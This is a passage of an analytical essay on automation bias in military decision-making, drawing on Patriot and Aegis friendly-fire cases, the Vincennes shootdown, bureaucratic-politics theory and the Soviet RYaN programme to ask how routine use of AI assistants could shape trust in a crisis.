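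The two sides disagree about how long approvals took, which only records of individual approvals could settle. They also disagree about whose trust was at fault. If commanders decided that everyone above a certain score was a target and asked officers to check only the person's sex, an officer who took 20 seconds was following orders and may not have been biased. If anyone overtrusted the system, it was whoever set the threshold. The outcome would be no better for the people on the list, but the remedy would be different, because training officers to be sceptical wouldn't help if their orders left them only the person's sex to check.

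### How both could be true

The finding that Israeli personnel were averse to AI in an experiment is compatible with the finding that some of them may have approved its recommendations in seconds during a war.

Workload is probably the main reason. A participant in an experiment has one decision to make and no others waiting. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. One officer reviewing 50 targets in an eight-hour day would have less than ten minutes for each, even without breaks. Participants in the 1993 experiment spotted failures well until they had other tasks to do, and nothing suggests that soldiers are different.

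Officers may also not know that a machine produced the recommendation, in which case they can't discount it for coming from one. Participants in the experiments were told where the advice came from, but in Israel, according to the NZ Herald, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was produced.

Officers can trust a machine less than they trust human analysts and still approve most of what it recommends. If they approve 90 percent of the strikes that analysts recommend and 80 percent of those that the machine recommends, a researcher comparing the two rates would correctly report algorithm aversion. A reporter who watched the same officers approve four out of five of the machine's recommendations might correctly report that they were rubber-stamping its advice.

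Time could matter too. People may be wary of a system at first and relax after a few hundred correct answers, so the same person could show aversion in the first week and complacency in the tenth month. This explanation bears most directly on routine use but has the least evidence behind it. The single-session studies can't test it, and the reports from Gaza don't track individual officers over time.

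CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Most of the experiments vary the first two and hold the organisation constant. They change the label or the interface and record how people answer. In a headquarters, though, the organisation sets the queue, decides whether reports name their source, and rewards officers either for clearing many items or for questioning a few.

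### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies follows the same people through months of daily use and then into a crisis, real or simulated. Participants in the 1993 experiment spent a total of two hours in the simulator. The West Point cadets made ten identifications, and the Australians watched 12 clips. The Gaza reports concern prolonged use in a real war, but they have no comparison group and their facts are disputed.

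A suitable experiment would start with a large number of similar staffs and give a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant in January. During the year, researchers would record how often people in those staffs open the source reports, how long they take to approve a summary, and how many planted errors they catch. In October, after the other staffs have had a day's training on the assistant, every staff would face the same unannounced crisis exercise with it.

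The assistant then gives half the staffs in each group a correct assessment of the central question, such as whether the warships are on an exercise, and gives the other half a false one. The raw reports contain enough information for a staff to tell whether its assessment is correct. The researchers count how many staffs follow the false assessment and how many reject the correct one.

It is necessary to count both how often staffs follow the assistant when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. If experienced staffs follow it more often in both cases, daily use has only made them more trusting. If they follow it more when it is right and less when it is wrong, daily use has calibrated their trust, which supports the case for early use. If they reject it more often in both cases, they have come to distrust it after a year of small errors.

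The experiment would have to be large. If 30 percent of the newcomers and 60 percent of the experienced staffs would follow the false assessment, researchers would need about 40 staffs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. They would need another 80 or so staffs to test the correct assessment. Giving each staff several questions would help less than it seems, because people who catch one false answer become suspicious of the rest. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about a real crisis, because officers in an exercise know that no lives are at risk.

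In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to everyone on the same day. That left no comparison group, so it lost its easiest chance to study how daily use affects people's trust in the system. It could have another chance as it moves the portal onto classified networks, if it gives the assistant to some randomly chosen headquarters six months before the others.

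## Patriot and Aegis: how settings and training carried into combat

American crews trained in peacetime on two air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and in combat crews of both shot down aircraft they should have left alone. Investigators examined the shootdowns closely and traced the Patriot ones back through twelve years of training and testing. The cases are still weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the crews at random.

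### How Patriot classifies and engages targets

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object, its computer uses the flight path and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The crew see this classification as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded signal called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The computer treats a missing reply as one sign that the object is hostile.

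The crew can identify objects themselves or let the computer do it. They also choose how the system engages targets. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives the crew few points at which to influence the computer. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-total automation made sense for that job, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984,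 it therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode.

### Twelve years between wars

The Army changed its mind about automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Apart from the clock fault at Dhahran, the Army was delighted with the system.

Patriot's combat record was worse than it looked. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots in the Dhahran area began engaging false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack there. A wartime Army document recorded that day's events as the interception of a Scud, so at least one engagement of a false target counted as a success. At first soldiers had no part in the decision to fire, though units later changed to a manual mode. Hawley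 also heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft. Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft, and the Army took that as a reason for confidence. CSET reports that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. Instructors measured success by whether crews could carry out set drills. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training also concentrated on ballistic missiles, and crews' skills in tracking aircraft "atrophied".

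The Army had warnings. Exercises had repeatedly shown that IFF was unreliable, and Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, said tests had revealed related communications problems as early as the start of the 1990s. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 advising caution about the automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Peacetime experience revealed faults, as supporters of early use expect, but the Army left them in place for a decade.

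### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

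The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Engineers had based the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq might have, and had made the criteria so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. Instructors had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

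Several other factors were unrelated to trust. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and a working IFF would have prevented the shootdown. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

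US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

Accounts differ on whether a person approved the Tornado shot. Breaking Defense describes Patriot batteries at the time as operating in automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, and CSET writes that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. If a person did approve the Tornado shot, the approval was a weak check, because that person had only a minute to decide, had only an icon to go on, and had been taught for years to trust it.

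### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any more launches. Some units kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, eleven days after the first shootdown, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre agreed. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. These reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement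 was weaker evidence than it seemed. Agreement among ten headquarters that all consult one AI model would be weaker evidence for much the same reason.

The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the battery's computer was still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready amounted to an order to fire. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The battery fired and killed White.

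Central Command's summary differs in stating that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles and that the crews mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that radar interference created a track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Better records might have settled the disagreement, but none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had accompanied the battalion before and during the invasion.

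The standby arrangement was sensible, but commanders introduced it in the middle of a war and had no time to train anyone in its side effects. This is good evidence for working out procedures before a crisis. It also suggests that a human check can fail when the person responsible for it doesn't know what the machine will do next. An officer who approves "preparation" by an AI agent would need to know whether the agent has permission to go further.

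### What the crews already knew

Some of what Riggs saw conflicts with the claim that crews trusted Patriot blindly. In the weeks before the invasion, the battalion's screens repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist, and sometimes showed friendly aircraft as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which built the system, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports about the problem. A Patriot unit in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but some of the units in Kuwait were not told. Raytheon's training simulator couldn't reproduce the tracks, so crews could not practise on them.

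The crews knew from recent experience that the system made mistakes. But Riggs's unnamed sources told him that the track on 2 April looked different from all the earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. Knowing what the usual errors looked like may have made this one more convincing. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked.

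About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also showed the second F/A-18 as a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, so they held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the crew of the battery that had hit White's aircraft saw fifteen missiles on their screen at once and lost contact with the command centre. They had authority to shoot but held fire because the battery's officers no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the crew's distrust of the system could also have got people killed.

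### Eleven engagements

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those successful and the ninth probably so. The other two engagements destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to Government Executive, the aircraft was an F-16 that the battery had wrongly identified as hostile after the battery's crew left the system on automatic to take cover.

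Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, an error rate of 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but the error rate per engagement is what matters to a crew about to fire. The Defense Science Board counted more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile would show its crews about as many false missiles as real ones.

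The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. The Army was operating in airspace full of friendly aircraft, with settings and training meant for a different kind of fight. Critics of AI in crises worry about this kind of mismatch, known as distribution shift.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence, Michael Vane, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent months on the question. His *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes two causes of the problem. Designers automated every function they could and left the crew to supervise the automation, a job that people do badly. Crews then relied on the automation more than was warranted.

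Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. To overrule the computer within a minute, an operator must know what else the symbol on her screen could be, which data would settle it, and what the system will do if she does nothing. An operator who knows none of this can still press the button, but she has no basis for disagreeing with the computer. The crews did what their instructors and commanders had taught them, and Hawley doesn't call them careless. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and a "blind faith in technology".

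Hawley had been warning about excessive trust in the system since 1992, so he had a stake in this diagnosis. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, both found that crews had learned to trust the system. The diagnosis fits the Tornado case best. In the F/A-18 case, the officer's ignorance of a setting mattered at least as much as excessive trust, though better training might have fixed both.

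The Air Force immediately went to the other extreme and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Getting approval takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight time usually allows, and Hawley says it was luck that no more missiles arrived.

The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew's explicit consent to each engagement but doesn't put the launchers on standby. The Army also added more checks to the chain of command, built incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

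By 2017 the Army had still not lengthened training substantially, and it continued to move soldiers to other posts before they mastered the job. Units had bought extra training equipment, but the Army had mostly not adopted the teaching method that Hawley's team developed for it. Errors like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script. The Army evidently found it easier to add a safety feature than to change how soldiers spend their first few years on the system.

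### How the Navy organised Aegis

Aegis is the air-defence system on many American cruisers and destroyers. It can do much the same as Patriot, including firing by itself, but CSET's comparison shows that the Navy organises the automation differently. It consists of separate rules, called doctrines, that a ship can switch on individually or together. One sends IFF queries within a chosen area, another assigns identities to tracks, and another removes clutter from the screen. Another alerts the crew to threats but leaves the firing to them. Only the Auto-Special doctrine fires without human action, at targets that meet set parameters. The captain decides which doctrines the ship uses, so the degree of automation depends on several deliberate choices instead of one default.

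People do more of the work on Aegis than on Patriot. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy instructors wrote in a 1991 training manual that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may well be faulty, and advised sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. The instructors wanted crews to train until their actions became "almost second nature".

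This is a healthier attitude than the Army's, but the same manual tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and it doesn't give the correct reply. A crew who followed that advice in Kuwait would probably have shot down the Tornado too, since its IFF was silent and they had one minute to decide. Actions that are second nature can also be hard to distinguish from the rote drills that the Army's board criticised. The manual appeared three years after the Navy's worst Aegis disaster, so it is weak evidence of how crews trained before the disaster.

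### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser shot it down seven minutes later. All 290 people aboard died, as an American diplomat recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

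The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and rules issued since then made clear that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian operation around the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had also recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield.

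In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviews the crew's errors. Soon after the airliner took off, a sailor's identification friend or foe (IFF) query picked up a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced the contact as an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had aimed his query at the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so he may have picked up another plane's reply. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre challenged the identification.

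The error about altitude is harder to explain, and the investigators never found a satisfactory reason for it. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. Three others agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, with the airliner above 13,000 feet.

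Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. But he thought the displays could be more useful to a captain, and he recommended studying whether the large screen could show if a contact was ascending or descending. Without that feature, the crew had to compare altitude readings while the ship turned hard at 30 knots with a jammed gun and gunboats nearby. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the threat.

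Crowe concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably, that the errors probably didn't change the outcome, and that Iran bore the main responsibility. His argument has some force, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and did not answer repeated warnings. But he was hardly a neutral judge. As the top American military officer, he had repeated the crew's errors in his first public account, which put the aircraft outside its normal air corridor, diving, at over 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this account with the investigation's findings that the aircraft was inside the corridor, climbing, and flying more slowly.

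CSET uses the Vincennes case as an example of bias against automation, and writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. According to Crowe's review, however, Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgment to people. The crew misread or misreported good data under stress, and the review doesn't describe anyone who saw the correct altitude and rejected it because it came from a machine. The case is therefore only weak evidence that Navy training made sailors distrust their equipment, though it is strong evidence that keeping people in charge doesn't prevent disaster.

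A more recent accident is further evidence that the Navy's approach does not fully solve the problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic.

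### Comparing the cases

| | Patriot, 2003 | USS Vincennes, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Automatic engagement, with launchers later on standby in some units | Sailors identified contacts and the captain gave the order to fire |
| Training | Set drills, fast reactions, trust in the system | Teamwork, with officers relying on reports from their sailors |
| Expectation | Iraqi missiles, possibly with chemical warheads | An Iranian attack around the holiday weekend |
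| Time to decide | About a minute for the Tornado, seconds for the F/A-18 | Less than five minutes |
| Who set the rules | Engineers wrote broad criteria, the Army set the default, and higher commanders set the rules of engagement | Higher commanders set the rules of engagement, and the captain judged hostile intent |
| Main error | Crews accepted a wrong classification | The crew misreported a correct altitude |

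The peacetime differences probably influenced the kind of mistake each crew made. The Army had taught soldiers to believe the icon, and they did so when it was wrong. The crew of the Vincennes relied on information passed by voice, and a false report spread among them while the correct figure was available on the system. But expectation and lack of time were present in both cases and may have mattered more than either service's attitude to automation. There have been too few shootdowns, in circumstances too different, to separate these causes with confidence.

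The two Patriot batteries on 2 April are a closer comparison because they had the same equipment, belonged to the same Army and faced similar false tracks that night. The one with more time checked the data and held fire. The day before the Vincennes disaster, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 in the same region. Peacetime organisation made crews more likely to trust their systems too much or misuse good data, but it did not make either error inevitable.

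### How far this applies to language models

Patriot has the narrow job of sorting flying objects into a few categories, and investigators could establish afterwards that the target had been a Tornado aircraft. Staffs seldom get such clear feedback on an AI assistant's judgments about a rival's intentions.

Patriot follows fixed rules, so the British board could see that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad and recommend tighter ones. A language model has no such set of rules to correct. Its developers can retrain it or change its instructions, but they then have to test whether the fault has gone and whether a new one has appeared.

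By 2003 the Army had used Patriot for 19 years, and exercises had revealed several of the faults that contributed to the shootdowns. No headquarters has comparable experience with any one language model. The Army's struggle to supervise such a narrow and well-known system is a reason to expect trouble with general-purpose AI, though it doesn't prove that every force will repeat the Army's mistakes.

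Other differences favour the assistant. It can explain an assessment in words and present alternatives, whereas a Patriot crew saw a symbol. Most of its output is text and does not launch weapons. The minister in the Strait Command example allows fifty minutes, more than ten times as long as Rogers had. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to check evidence other than the assistant's conclusion, as the officers of the southern battery did when they examined the flight data. At Strait Command, that would mean reading the source reports. This takes much longer than pressing a tab, and only one analyst is left to do it.

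## How peacetime procedures carried into earlier emergencies

Patriot and Aegis crews took their peacetime settings and training into combat. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale, because leaders in a crisis have a few days or even a few minutes to act and can mostly order only what some organisation has already planned and practised. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much this limits leaders' choices.

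### Choosing from what an organisation can already do

Graham Allison argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) that a government's actions depend on the large organisations that collect the information, draw up the options and carry out the orders. The usual explanation, which treats an action as one person's reasoned choice, leaves them out. Each organisation works through standard operating procedures, fixed ways of handling recurring tasks. Staffs combine these procedures into rehearsed programmes, such as blockading a coast or mobilising an army, and any organisation has only a few. In a crisis, leaders choose among these programmes using information that other procedures have produced. They can adjust a programme's details, but nobody can write and rehearse a new one in a week. Allison therefore predicts an organisation's next actions from its current ones.

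His case was the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Officials decided on 4 October to send a U-2 spy plane over the western end of the island, but the flight that found the missiles didn't take place until the 14th. For part of those ten days, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, while the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly.

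Procedures also shaped President Kennedy's options. He and most of his advisers at first preferred a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed bombing missile sites, airports, storage depots and artillery. Its commander would promise no more than 90 percent success against the missiles. One reason was that American manuals classified this type of missile as "mobile", so planners assumed that the Soviets might move some before the bombers arrived. In the second week somebody checked more closely and found that moving one took six days. The small strike then became a real option, but Kennedy had already announced a blockade.

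So a word in a peacetime manual helped to remove one of the president's options. This may have been fortunate, because Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear warheads that Washington didn't know about. But Allison wrote before the government opened most of its files, and he called parts of his reconstruction speculative.

Allison's other famous example is Russia in July 1914. Tsar Nicholas II wanted to mobilise against Austria without threatening Germany. He ordered a partial mobilisation on 29 July, but his generals and foreign minister talked him out of it the next day, partly because it would have disrupted the plan for full mobilisation. Allison slightly oversimplifies this when he writes that the army offered the tsar only full mobilisation or none.

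*Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1986) examines how such routines might contribute to war. Germany's decisions that same week show why the question is hard to answer. On 1 August Kaiser Wilhelm II thought that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia instead. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The staff had kept a plan for a mainly eastern deployment until 1913 and then stopped updating it. But after the war, the general who had run the military railways published a book arguing that he could have turned most of the army around. If he was right, the belief that the timetable could not change constrained Germany's leaders more than the timetable itself. Many historians would add that leaders in Berlin and Vienna had accepted the risk of war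 for reasons unrelated to railway timetables.

Either kind of limit could apply to a headquarters that has worked through AI for a year. At Strait Command, the staff can deliver an AI-drafted recommendation within the minister's fifty minutes. They may also have other ways to produce a recommendation that they don't think of because they haven't used them since January.

### Leaders who intervene

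Stephen Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, thought that arguments like Allison's made presidents look much weaker than they are. A president picks his senior officials, decides who gets to speak to him and can move a job from one agency to another. When a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October 1962, Kennedy vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb the missile base responsible. Richard Nixon's opening to China was a large change from what the State Department had done the year before.

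Krasner accepts that organisations set policy when the president isn't paying attention, and that their procedures limit how well anyone can carry out an order. But he argues that inattention is a choice. He also objects to the theory on moral grounds, because it gives leaders an excuse. If the bureaucracy made the decision, voters have nobody to punish. The objection still applies, since a minister who sends destroyers on the strength of an AI assessment could blame the AI.

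A few fixed procedures can produce many different actions, just as six kinds of chess piece with fixed moves allow more games than anyone could ever play. Officials can combine old programmes in new ways, as Kennedy did when he joined a naval blockade to a slow diplomatic approach that gave the Soviet leader time to back down.

But a leader in a crisis can't attend to every routine operation. On the day that Kennedy vetoed the air strike, another U-2, on a routine mission to collect air samples near the North Pole, lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. Nobody had thought to cancel the flight. The Air Force sent up interceptors from Alaska to protect it, and because of the raised alert they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), along with an intercontinental missile test that went ahead on schedule in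 California the day before.

More recent work also falls between the two positions. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025), a review of research in the field, concludes that bureaucrats shape major international events but that scholars have neglected some groups of officials. For routine AI use, Krasner's argument suggests looking at which outputs a leader is likely to examine. A minister is much more likely to question a recommendation to send warships than to ask who checked the paragraph about the other side's exercise.

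### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Allison's account takes for granted that organisations follow their written procedures. Often they don't, and the people who depend on them may not know.

In clear weather on 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The aircraft belonged to the same operation, which had enforced a no-fly zone for nearly three years without a serious accident. Both pairs were under the control of an AWACS, a radar plane whose crew was there to direct and warn friendly aircraft. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar, studied the case for years and published *Friendly Fire* in 2000.

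He looked for the incompetent person or broken machine that would explain it and didn't find one that was enough. He found a set of rules that nobody was following as written:

- No aircraft was supposed to enter the zone until fighters had searched it with their radar. The helicopters worked from a small base just inside the border and regularly went in earlier, with permission from the AWACS.
- Everyone inside the zone was supposed to use one radio frequency. Helicopter crews usually stayed on the one for the journey in, and their radios could not handle the fighters' anti-jamming mode anyway.
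- Aircraft were supposed to change their identification code at the border. The Black Hawk crews did not know this, and nobody had corrected them.
- AWACS crews were responsible for every aircraft in the zone. In practice they paid little attention to helicopters, which flew low among mountains and kept vanishing from the radar.

Most of these habits made sense to the people who had them. The helicopter crews would have lost hours waiting for the fighters, and the AWACS controllers had jets to look after. The habits also worked day after day because fighters and helicopters seldom met.

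On 14 April, the lead pilot had reason to believe he was the first to enter the zone. He picked up two slow contacts, tried the identification system without getting a steady friendly reply, and twice reported the contacts to the AWACS. Nobody aboard told him about the Black Hawks, though controllers had spoken to the helicopter crews that morning. The two pilots flew past to look, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, and fired. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds.

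Snook called the process practical drift, in which what people do slowly departs from what the rules require. In his account, planners write rules for an operation in which every unit depends closely on the others. Day to day, the units work almost independently, so each adapts the rules to its own work. Each unit knows its own shortcuts but assumes the others still follow the rules as written. When something later brings the units together, each needs the others to follow rules they dropped long ago.

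The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a related process, the "normalisation of deviance", in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely. Her term refers to one group gradually redefining a warning sign as acceptable, whereas practical drift involves several groups that adapt separately and lose track of what the others are doing.

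Practical drift could easily affect the checking of AI output. Suppose the rules at Strait Command require an analyst to compare each summary with its source reports. She has mostly stopped, since the summaries are good and mistakes get corrected the next day. The ministry has stopped asking for the source reports because it assumes that four analysts have read them. An allied headquarters pastes the summary into its own briefing on the same assumption. This saves time for most of the year, but on the night of the collision all three staffs rely on a check that nobody has done.

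Snook's explanation has weaknesses. Some drift is healthy, because written rules are often so impractical that an organisation following all of them would get little done. Determined investigators will find broken rules in almost any organisation, including those that never have an accident. The drift also left the pilots with a visual check as a safeguard, but they misidentified the helicopters at close range. And the accident happened on an ordinary working day, not in a confrontation between states. It does show that shortcuts can go three years without causing an accident before circumstances combine to make them dangerous.

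### RYaN and the signs of a nuclear attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union routinely looked for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. Unlike the drifting rules in Iraq, this routine was intended for a crisis. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, and Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced it in May 1981. Soviet leaders remembered June 1941, when Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of the German invasion, and they did not intend to be surprised again.

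The idea was sensible enough, since a government about to start a nuclear war would have to do many unusual things first, some of them visible from the street. Much of what is known of the details comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence and later published some of Moscow's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and find out how officials and their families would leave the capital. They were also to watch blood-donor centres and report any rise in the price paid for blood, although British donors were not paid. Moscow assumed that church leaders and bankers might get advance notice. By the middle of the decade, according to East German secret police files, the list had grown to 292 indicators.

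The KGB also had a computer model. The best public description is in a 1990 report to the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the government declassified in 2015. Programmers gave the model about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, and intelligence from abroad helped keep it up to date. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously weak below 40, because the Americans might be tempted to strike first. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

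Nobody could check this number against a real case, because no superpower had ever launched a nuclear first strike. The weights and thresholds were therefore opinions, although a figure of 45 looks more like a measurement. The number indicated how worried leaders should be, not whether an attack was coming, and it gave leaders who were already worried more reason to order officers abroad to look harder for signs of one.

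Gordievsky says that he and his colleagues in London didn't believe the West was planning an attack. They still reported the signs Moscow had asked for, because it wanted regular reports and an officer who kept finding nothing looked lazy or politically unreliable. Officers were instructed to report what they had seen, with little room to say whether they thought it meant anything. In Moscow, reports from many capitals then seemed to confirm one another, so headquarters asked for more.

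The KGB created this kind of loop without a language model, and AI could make one better or worse. Strait Command's staff have to include the assistant's estimate in every incident report, even when an honest officer would have left that box blank. An assistant can also read millions of reports and find something unusual about blood supplies every week. But if its users also asked it to look for signs that no attack was coming, and gave those equal space, it might give a more balanced picture than the KGB's officers, who had careers to protect, dared to give.

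### How dangerous was 1983?

RYaN was running in 1983, a very bad year for US-Soviet relations. In March President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a missile defence programme. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise that rehearsed procedures, some of them new, for releasing nuclear weapons. According to Gordievsky, Moscow sent its stations an urgent message during the exercise that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert in response.

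The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and that Perroots had made a fortunate decision without knowing how much was at stake.

Several historians think the 1983 Able Archer war scare is overstated. Simon Miles makes the case in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), and Vojtech Mastny and Mark Kramer have reached similar conclusions from Eastern bloc archives. Warsaw Pact intelligence services followed NATO's autumn exercises every year and knew that Able Archer was one of them. Nobody has found records of the Soviet leadership discussing the exercise as a likely attack. RYaN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear strike, was still being built in 1983, and many of the documents that make it look impressive date from later. Much of the evidence for the scare comes from Gordievsky,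 who knew what Moscow was telling the KGB's London station but not what the Politburo believed. CIA analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really expect war.

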